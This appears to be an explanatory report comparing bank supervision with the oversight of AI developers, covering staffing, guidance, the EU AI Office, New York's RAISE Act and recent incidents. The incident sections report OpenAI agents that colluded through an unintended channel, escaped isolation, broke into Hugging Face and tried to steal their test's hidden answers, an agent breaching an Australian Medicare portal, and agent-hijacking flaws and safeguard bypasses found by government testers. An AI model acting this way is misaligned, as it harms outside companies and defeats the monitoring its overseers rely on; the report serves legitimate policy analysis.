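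Supervision can also be fast, because an examiner can ask a bank about a new practice without waiting for a rule change. But supervisors don't always act quickly. The San Francisco team spent more than six months drafting a confidential agreement with Silicon Valley Bank, longer than the SEC took to introduce circuit breakers for the whole market. The time a regulator takes to make rules is therefore a poor measure of how fast it could respond, and it may still respond slowly when its legal powers allow it to act fast.

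### Staff and scale

Supervisors also need enough people with the right skills to keep up. The table uses figures that Tarullo collected from several sources, because the agencies don't report their supervisory staff in a standard way.

| | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve supervisory staff | 2,448 (2001) | about 3,700 (2022) | 51% |
| OCC examiners | 1999 | 2024 | about 27% |
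| Assets of the five largest bank groups | $2.3 trillion (1999) | $13.2 trillion (2024) | 483%, or 213% after inflation |
| Trading assets of the same groups | $340 billion (1999) | $2.1 trillion (2024) | 520%, or 235% after inflation |

After inflation, the largest groups' assets grew to about 3.1 times their former size, while the Federal Reserve had about 1.5 times as many supervisors. Assets per supervisor had therefore roughly doubled before the agencies began cutting staff in 2025.

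This comparison makes the shortage look worse than it was. The largest groups grew partly by buying other banks that regulators already supervised. For example, Chase Manhattan and J.P. Morgan ranked third and fourth in 1999 and merged the next year. Total assets at all insured banks and thrifts rose from about $6.9 trillion in 1999 to about $24 trillion in 2024, according to the FDIC, which is a little less than double after inflation. On that basis, assets per Federal Reserve supervisor rose by only about a quarter. Tarullo also points out that examining one $10 billion bank takes fewer hours than examining five $2 billion banks, although he thinks the growth in assets and in trading businesses far outweighs this saving.

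Tarullo is more worried about skills. Until the 1990s, a supervisor mostly had to judge whether a bank had checked its borrowers and their collateral, but a supervisor at one of the largest groups may now have to judge whether a complicated set of derivatives protects the bank against a rise in interest rates. Junior supervisors used to learn the job at small banks, but Tarullo thinks this experience is no longer very relevant to the largest ones. He thinks it very unlikely that the average supervisor at a large bank has the expertise to find risks that the rules don't cover. People who do have it can earn much more at the banks or at the consulting firms that serve them.

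That is Tarullo's judgement, and no agency has published a test of its examiners' skills. But it fits the FDIC's own review of Signature Bank, which found that the agency had struggled to fill its team there and that some of the people it did find lacked suitable experience for a bank changing so quickly. More staff would have fixed the shortage but not the lack of experience.

### Bank supervisors and banks' own AI

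Banks now use AI in lending, fraud detection, customer service and trading, so their supervisors have had to deal with the technology too. Their experience is the closest test of whether an experienced supervisor can keep up with AI, although it involves companies that use AI systems rather than those that build the most capable models.

Since 2011, American agencies have had guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank will lose money because a model is wrong or misused. On April 17, 2026, they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which describes good practice over a model's whole life. The bank states what the model is for and tests it. Independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed then look for faults. The bank normally validates the model before using it and afterwards compares its predictions with what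 happened. Models that affect large portfolios or help a bank meet regulatory requirements get the most scrutiny.

A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies justify the exclusion by calling these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older forms of machine learning. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consulting firm's briefing, still described that request as planned.

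There are better reasons for the exclusion than novelty. The guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. A bank can check such a model's predictions of loan defaults by waiting a year and counting the defaults, but there may be no single correct answer against which to check a chatbot's advice or an agent's long series of actions. Banks also buy many of these systems from outside suppliers, who may not share the code or the training data. Detailed advice on AI agents issued in April 2026 might also have been out of date within a year, whereas the old guidance lasted 15 years.

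Even so, the revision created a gap, because the 2011 guidance had no such exception. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the revised guidance leaves bankers to sort out many of the risks of AI, especially agents, for themselves. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded systems are still subject to the general risk management expectations for all banks. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, makes a similar point to bankers, while accepting that regulators see definitive guidance as impractical at the current speed of progress.

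The exclusion also matters less than it seems, because the guidance is not enforceable for any kind of model. The agencies will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. They can act only if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice, and they can do so for generative AI too.

Examiners started asking banks about AI before they had new guidance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on June 12 that regulators had begun raising it in routine examinations, only eight weeks after leaving generative AI out of the guidance. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published more detailed help for examiners, with questions they may ask, documents they may request and tiers for ranking risks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting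 AI* (2026).

By October the questions had become more urgent. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three leading American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, relied on AI agents for cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks for better plans to recover from an attack or breakdown. The report relies on six unnamed people and describes what officials asked, but not whether they could judge the answers.

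Banks may not always understand the AI they use. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 percent said they already used AI, but 46 percent said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. Supervisors usually learn about a new practice by questioning the people who run it, which works less well when those people are themselves relying on what a supplier tells them.

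On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, titled *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title comes from an executive order under which federal agencies now use that term for AI. The framework covers 16 topics, including permitted uses, human control, testing and recovery from failure. It suggests ranking AI systems by how much harm they could do, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people watch them. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a very advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

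This is a sensible answer to the pacing problem because the ranking does not depend on how any particular model works, so a bank can still apply it when a better model arrives. The OCC also calls the framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly. The framework came less than seven months after the April exclusion, but almost four years after the release of ChatGPT.

The agency could move this quickly partly because the framework requires little. It mostly describes what examiners "may" consider or what controls "could" be appropriate. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells clients that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC's new limits on formal demands had taken effect two days earlier. An examiner who finds that a bank can't reliably stop one of its AI agents may now have to show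 that this could materially harm the bank's finances before she can demand a fix. She may be able to show this for an agent that makes payments, but it will be harder for one whose likely failures are unfamiliar.

Some politicians want the agencies to go further. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop their recent limits on supervisory criticism because the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-related threats. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which have kept agentic AI out of their guidance.

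Others think existing powers are enough or worry more about overreach. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported in July that Bowman has called for lighter oversight of low-risk uses. She has a reasonable case, since AI can help banks detect fraud and defend against hackers. A bank that must validate every drafting tool as strictly as a loan-approval system will be slower to adopt these useful systems too.

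So far, bank supervisors have done fairly well at noticing that AI matters and asking about it. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how well they understand the answers, because examinations are confidential. There is little evidence yet on whether they will act in time, but the record at Silicon Valley Bank suggests that they are most likely to fail by acting too late.

### AI tools for supervisors

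Regulators might keep up better if they used AI themselves, and some already do. The FCA has used automated tools to scan about 100,000 websites a day for signs of scams. The European Central Bank has software that searches supervisory documents and helps check the forms that banks submit when they appoint executives. The OCC wrote its new framework with help from AI, though a person reviewed and approved the text.

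Tarullo hopes AI could do much more. After rejecting several other reforms as too small or impractical, he suggests that the agencies build their own model and give it everything they know about banks, including confidential examination records and the banks' communications. The model would look for unusual patterns and possible weaknesses. Examiners would investigate each warning and file a report, and their superiors would have to record whether they accepted, changed or rejected its conclusions.

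This design addresses two of the weaknesses he finds in supervision. A model could read far more than any team of examiners and would give smaller banks some of the analysis that only the largest now receive. It would also have no career to protect, which is what makes examiners reluctant to raise risks outside the official priorities. After a failure, investigators could use the written record to see who had received the warning and what they did with it.

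Tarullo notes that a model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had pointed to a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, and that nobody seems to have followed it up. A more sophisticated model might have given a clearer warning, but the existing model's warning was already clear enough to justify a phone call. The record of decisions he proposes might therefore help more than the AI, and he acknowledges that agencies could introduce it now.

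More warnings could also create a bottleneck. Suppose a model flags 10 possible problems a week at each of 100 banks, and an examiner needs a day to investigate each one:

10 × 100 × 1 day = 1,000 examiner-days a week, or 200 full-time examiners.

AI agents could do some of the investigating, but the agency would have to decide how far to trust them. Examiners might also treat the model's warnings as a new checklist, which would recreate the problem Tarullo wants to solve. He expects rough early results and suggests starting with trial runs. He thinks AI should drive supervision only after it has worked well as a supplement for a long time.

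The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann are more doubtful about using AI to prevent financial crises. In *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Regulations and the Impact on Financial Stability* (2023), they argue that AI does best where there is plenty of data, the rules and goals stay fixed, and mistakes do little damage. Scanning for scam websites fits this description, as does much of the routine work of checking individual banks. Preventing crises does not fit, since a typical developed country has one only about once in 43 years and each has different causes, so a model has very few examples to learn from.

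Banks would also react to the supervisor's model. If they learned which patterns it flagged, they could take similar risks in a form it did not detect, much as they once shortened their credit lines to 364 days. A bank's own AI might find such gaps faster than its lawyers do now. If banks and supervisors all relied on models from the same few companies, they might miss the same risks.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI could also make crises much faster. In a panic, each bank has to decide whether to keep lending to the others or pull its money out before they do. AI systems that make this decision almost instantly could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Regulators might then have to respond in less time than the weekend they had in March 2023.

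They suggest that authorities develop their own AI, connect it directly to banks' systems to test how banks would respond to a policy, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically when certain conditions are met. Automatic lending would avoid the delay while officials meet and argue, but officials would lose the chance to refuse, and banks that could count on the money would have less reason to prepare for a panic themselves.

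## How AI oversight has performed so far

The most direct evidence available is the record of the handful of new bodies that oversee companies building AI, since bank supervisors have mostly dealt with companies that use it. That record is very short. The European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in 2027.

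### What each body can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents and access to a model to evaluate it, and can order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have technical staff but no power to demand anything from AI companies. The British institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test models that companies choose to share, sometimes before release.

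In June 2026 President Trump issued an order that expanded this voluntary approach. Kelly's *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* describes the order as a framework for voluntary cybersecurity reviews of "covered frontier models". Companies can decline a review, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to decline. A cybersecurity review also need not test whether a model might deceive its developer.

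Congress has discussed going further. Kelly mentions a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would establish CAISI by law. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train. The bill was still a proposal in September, when Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that New York might look into a similar requirement.

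Among the states, California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance, with what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

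| Body | Powers or duties begin | How it learns what a developer is doing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | August 2026 | Can demand documents and access to models |
| UK AI Security Institute | No legal powers | Tests models that companies share |
| CAISI (United States) | No legal powers | Tests models that companies share |
| California | January 2026 | Company reports and protected whistleblowers |
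| New York | January 2027 | Company reports and registration |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Company reports, plus independent audits from 2028 |

The penalties differ even more than the powers. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalties for a first violation are

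European Union: $30 billion × 3% = $900 million

New York: $1 million, or about 0.003% of revenue.

A fine of that size in New York would not worry such a company much, though it might still care about any bad publicity or lawsuit that followed.

### New York's bank regulator takes on AI

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an AI oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers. The office reports to the department's superintendent. The department was also the state supervisor of Signature Bank, which failed in 2023.

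The arrangement resembles bank supervision. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and split the office's costs. They must also send confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches the one in the department's existing cybersecurity rules for financial firms.

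Bank examiners mainly work by inspecting banks directly, but the RAISE Act does not give New York's bank regulator that power over the AI developers it oversees. The act has no clause that lets officials enter a company, question its staff or test a model. The office will read what developers send it, and it can pass reports to the attorney general, who can sue a developer that files nothing, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework.

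The law also defines a reportable incident narrowly. There are four grounds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
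- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Many serious warnings would not qualify under the first three grounds, because nobody was hurt. This is roughly as if a bank had to report a hole in its accounts only after depositors had lost money. But under a broader definition, a small office could receive thousands of reports of trivial faults and overlook the important ones. The Federal Reserve's leaders say demands over paperwork caused a similar problem there. The law lets the office add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could widen the definition in practice without new legislation.

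New York politicians have proposed a second AI law before the first has taken effect, so they can't be responding to how well the first one worked. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes the proposal, which includes independent audits by state-licensed auditors, more authority to examine how companies develop models, and possible limits on computing power.

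A White House official, by contrast, told Newsday that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge some of them in court. That complaint is weaker for the requirements that California and New York share. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York's office may also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if one is ever adopted. But the conflict could grow if Illinois's audits and New York's second law diverge.

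States could also share what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York send other states confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help a state with no AI office of its own, but the shared reports would have the same gaps as those New York receives.

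### Staff and pay

New York's office hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, less than four months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened registration on November 10 and that the attorney general was still hiring for a separate enforcement unit a week later. The state announced a research centre on November 10 that will study whether AI systems are safe and hard to manipulate, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The centre may eventually supply some of the technical knowledge the office lacks.

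The EU's AI Office is much larger, but most of its staff work outside its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that more than 40 of the office's roughly 140 people worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that 36 people were responsible for evaluating the most advanced models.

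In GAO's audit of the OCC, about 720 examiners oversaw 20 large banks, which is also 36 people, but for each bank:

720 examiners ÷ 20 banks = 36 examiners per bank.

The AI Office's 36 people have to cover every leading developer that sells in Europe. If they concentrated on the top three, they would have 12 people for each. The comparison with banks isn't entirely fair, because a large bank has hundreds of business lines and branches, while a frontier developer may have only a few models that matter. Even so, 12 people is a small team to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

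The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission was adding staff as enforcement began.

The EU AI Office has been slow to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office, which then had about 125 staff, still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed an adviser. Transformer also found that the office had attracted some strong researchers, including one from Google and one from the UK AI Security Institute. The hire from the UK institute helped Brussels but did not increase the total number of experts working for governments.

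Pay is part of the problem. In 2025 the British institute, which had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, a very high salary for the British civil service. Around the same time, Anthropic advertised some research posts at $315,000 to $560,000, roughly 1.7 to 3 times as much, not counting any shares. Tarullo describes the same difficulty at the bank agencies, but those agencies can at least train examiners on thousands of small banks. New AI officials have no comparable pool of small frontier developers on which to learn the job.

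CAISI has even less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2026 budget year, enough to employ perhaps 20 or 30 researchers at the pay AI companies offer, with nothing left for computing.

The European Commission also lists promoting innovation among the AI Office's duties, and one of the office's six units works on "excellence in AI and robotics". Japan's nuclear regulator and the American offshore drilling agency sat alongside officials with other goals, and investigators blamed this for some of the regulators' leniency. Unlike the drilling agency, the AI Office does not earn revenue from the companies it oversees, so the conflict between its duties is probably weaker.

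### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI Office's first real test began about two weeks before it got its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Narayan writes that the agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Next Web adds that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own test.

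Officials seem to have learned about this late. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI for the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". He may not have known everything the AI Office knew, since companies send it confidential documents. But the European Commission lists serious-incident reports among the documents that developers of the riskiest models must submit, a duty that had applied since August 2025. If OpenAI did report the incident promptly, nobody told Benifei.

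The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators had also struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Yet Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. While access was voluntary, Anthropic could choose which part of the EU saw its model, and it chose an agency that helps with defence over the one that would soon be able to fine it. A company might have good reasons for that choice, but it shows a weakness of voluntary access.

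After August 2 the office moved fairly quickly at first, sending its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions were sensible. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

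Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the EU, describes the office as very cooperative until August. The office also has channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter as much as the formal requests because they let the office hear about a problem from someone other than the company.

Progress on the break-ins themselves has been slower. The table shows what is publicly known about the timing.

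| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| August 2 | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| August 24 | It sends general requests for information |
| Mid-October | Reports emerge that it is looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | The Commission questions both companies about the incidents |
| December 6 | It is still assessing their replies |

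*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the inquiry in October, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the questions to the companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents had attacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and that formal investigations could open as early as December. The office has therefore taken more than four months to reach the point where it might open a case. METR recently estimated that the length of task the best models can complete doubles in about that time.

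Four months is not slow by the standards of bank supervision. The San Francisco team spent longer than that on a draft agreement with Silicon Valley Bank, and it already had examiners who knew the bank. The AI Office had to start with new staff, new powers and no precedents. Lawyers also dispute how far the AI Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market, but most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. If the Act does not cover such models, the office can't use its new powers on some of the most dangerous systems until companies are ready to sell them.

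On the four tests, the office did not see the danger in advance and seems to have had little chance to. Judging by its August questions, it seems to have understood what to ask. It has not yet acted against either company, and it is too early to say what it will learn. New York's office would not necessarily have done better, even if its law had been in force. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so deception would have been the only ground for requiring OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI could have argued that its agents had tricked a testing system during a test, which the law partly excuses, although the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception.

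### The Medicare portal

The effect of having no duty to report is clearer in an Australian case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

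Even if the breach came on the last day of June and the news on the first day of September, the delay was 63 days:

63 days ÷ 3 days = 21.

The delay was at least 21 times the 72 hours that New York will allow. During that time officials could not check what the agent had seen, close the gap it had used or warn other agencies with similar portals.

New York's 72-hour reporting rule would probably not have covered the breach even if Australia had adopted it, because a minor intrusion into a data portal causes no deaths and far less than $1 billion of damage. The deadline also runs from when the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, so the 72 hours don't begin if the company's own monitoring misses what its agent did. A reporting law depends on companies noticing their own failures, so an overseer needs some way to check the monitoring as well as the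 reports.

Australia failed the test of seeing the risk, so it could not attempt the other tests for at least two months. Its officials could have done little differently because they had no supervisory relationship with OpenAI. The case is closer to the 737 MAX than to Silicon Valley Bank. Boeing's staff knew about the more powerful software and the FAA did not, whereas the bank's examiners had most of the facts but hesitated.

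The prime minister at least responded quickly once he knew, and by November the government was planning tougher rules. The government will have learned the right lesson if those rules address the delay rather than simply add new requirements.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The most thorough published assessment of a developer's safety so far came from a private group, METR, which released its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, was low for its own models.

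METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

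Silicon Valley Bank's first examiners let strong results outweigh weak risk management, whereas METR accepted a good result but refused to treat it as evidence that the controls worked. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, each more capable model needs a new safety argument, and new models arrive every few months.

The review also made public a critical judgement of a company that has not failed, which bank supervisors almost never do. The public can read METR's reasons now and compare them with what happens later. Publishing bank ratings and the reasons for them would remove much of the uncertainty about supervisors' record, but a harsh rating could start a run on a bank. An AI developer has no depositors who might panic, so this argument for secrecy is weaker. Secrecy may still be necessary to protect trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

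METR has no legal powers, however. It saw the withheld examples because Anthropic let it, and a company that disliked a review could give it less access next time. It also can't order fixes. On the four tests, METR saw a good deal and seems to have understood it, but it had to rely on Anthropic or a government to act. A developer that agrees to such a review is probably more careful than one that refuses, so we can't assume that METR would reach the same verdict at other developers.

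### Flaws that government testers found

Government bodies have also found problems before anyone was known to have exploited them. OpenAI describes the best-documented case in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents could have taken control of the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

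The British institute tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave it access to internal tools, and the institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to changes in the product.

Both bodies passed the first three tests in these cases. They saw a risk, understood it well enough to demonstrate it, and got it fixed quickly without any power to compel the company. This is a better result than most of the bank inquiries found, and it counts against the view that officials can't understand the technology. But both the company and the testers wanted these flaws fixed, and the fixes cost little. Bank supervisors also get many small problems fixed without resistance. They tend to fail when a fix would cost the bank a lot of money, as it would have at Silicon Valley Bank. Nobody has yet published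 a comparable AI case, in which CAISI or the British institute asked a developer to delay a profitable model.

The account also comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose. A company has reason to publicise findings it dealt with in a day and to say less about the others.

The British institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), but the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to find a general method of getting biological-weapons advice rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. This measure is useful because testers can repeat the exercise on the next model to see whether safeguards have improved. It doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the institute, since developers had their own reasons to strengthen these safeguards.

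### What would make the record informative

The record so far is far too short to say whether any of these bodies reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that, without effective oversight, there were a 10 percent chance of one each year. The chance of getting through the AI Office's first four months without one would still be

0.9^(4/12) ≈ 97%.

A quiet start is therefore almost equally likely whether the office is excellent or useless. The lack of fines is also weak evidence, because by early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation under these rules, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect.

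The episodes are more informative about where oversight is likely to fail. In the two cases governments handled worst, officials lacked the information, whereas bank supervisors usually had it and failed to act. That could be a lasting difference between the industries or a stage every new regulator goes through. The Federal Reserve has had more than a century to arrange its access to banks. If the AI Office gets better information and then is slow to act on it, its record will start to resemble that of bank supervisors.

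There is even less evidence on overreach. No government body is known to have blocked a safe model, but nobody has published what it cost more than 30 companies to answer the August requests, or whether the answers justified that cost. The four episodes also came to light because something went wrong or somebody chose to publish, so they aren't a fair sample of AI oversight, just as failed banks aren't a fair sample of bank supervision.

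Better figures will take time. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028. New York's law requires its incident figures to be anonymous and combined, so readers won't be able to tell which developer had which problem. They could still learn a lot if the offices published the right combined figures, starting with how many days companies took to discover incidents and then to report them.

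The most useful addition would be how officials heard about each incident. With two separate sources, such as company reports and whistleblowers, they can estimate how many incidents they are missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose companies report 20 incidents, whistleblowers and outside researchers report 10, and 5 of these are the same. Companies then reported half of the incidents that the other source found, which suggests that they report about half of all incidents:

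estimated total = 20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40.

Officials would know of 25 of the estimated 40 incidents (20 + 10 − 5) and miss about 15. The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent. If both tend to pick up the same obvious incidents, the true total is higher. Still, officials could roughly estimate the number of hidden problems, which nobody has done for banks. The AI Office already has the two channels it needs.

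Governments could publish how many models they tested before release, how many days they had, how many serious flaws they found and what share of those the developer fixed before launch. They should also publish how many of their warnings turned out to be wrong and how many releases those warnings delayed. Otherwise an office could increase its number of findings just by objecting to more things.

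Several bodies may also test the same model, some with legal powers and some without. If each recorded its findings before seeing the others', researchers could check whether the AI Office's right to demand access helps it find flaws that voluntary testers miss. This would be AI's closest equivalent to the rotation of federal and state bank examiners, which produced some of the best evidence on supervision.

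## Which features of banking carry over to AI

The new AI bodies haven't existed long enough to show whether they work, so people who design AI oversight still rely heavily on banking as a model. They want to copy different parts of bank regulation, from international agreements to examiners who work inside the firm. The evidence from banking supports some of these parts better than others.

### Finance as a template

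In January 2024, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, recommended cooperation between countries on finance as an example for AI. He said that no country could deal with AI alone and that governments could "to a certain extent leverage from this experience" of coordinating on financial stability (Prakash, 2024, *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*).

The Basel rules are a fair example of success. Banks' core capital has risen from less than 10 percent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to 14.3 percent, according to figures from Hernández de Cos, who now runs the Bank for International Settlements, reported by Starling Insights. But the Basel Committee can't force countries to adopt its agreements, and the United States still hasn't put the last part of the 2017 agreement into effect.

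Suneet Muru, an analyst at GlobalData, told Verdict that financial regulation might be a poor fit for AI. Luke Budka of the consultancy Definition objected more specifically that people can already run freely available models on their own computers and that governments disagree about whether to restrict AI at all. The objection about governments is weaker than it sounds, because the Basel rules also began among a small group of rich countries. The objection about freely available models is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor always has a bank to visit, whereas anyone can run a model once its developer has published the weights.

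Harker, who headed the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, also calls bank examination a good template, but he is writing about banks' own use of AI. An examiner doesn't need to know how a model was trained to check whether a bank can switch off the payment agent that runs on it. Judging the company that trained the model takes different skills, so even if Harker is right, we can't infer much about overseeing frontier AI developers from his argument.

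### Examiners at an AI developer

Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials would first receive regular reports on the developer's work, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more documents, interview staff at any level and sit in on internal meetings.

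At first, the supervisors would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. They could also slow a release so that hospitals, power companies and other critical institutions had time to prepare. And they would learn about models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU's rules may not cover.

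A more ambitious version would give each developer its own permanent team, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. In 2014, it had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups. An equivalent AI team would see whatever the developer's own safety staff rely on, which could include logs of what models did, the reasoning models write out before they answer, and versions of a model without its usual refusals. The team would normally check how the developer manages risk, and repeat a safety test itself when the result looked surprising. If it needed to examine a model's weights, it would do so at the developer's offices, because a second copy in a government building would give thieves another target.

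This would not cost much. Twenty people at each of five developers would make a team of 100. At the salaries Anthropic advertised for some research posts in 2025, the annual bill would be

100 × $315,000 to $560,000 = about $32 million to $56 million.

A levy on developers could easily cover the cost. Hiring the staff would be harder, since the EU's AI Office has only 36 people to evaluate the most advanced models and has struggled to hire.

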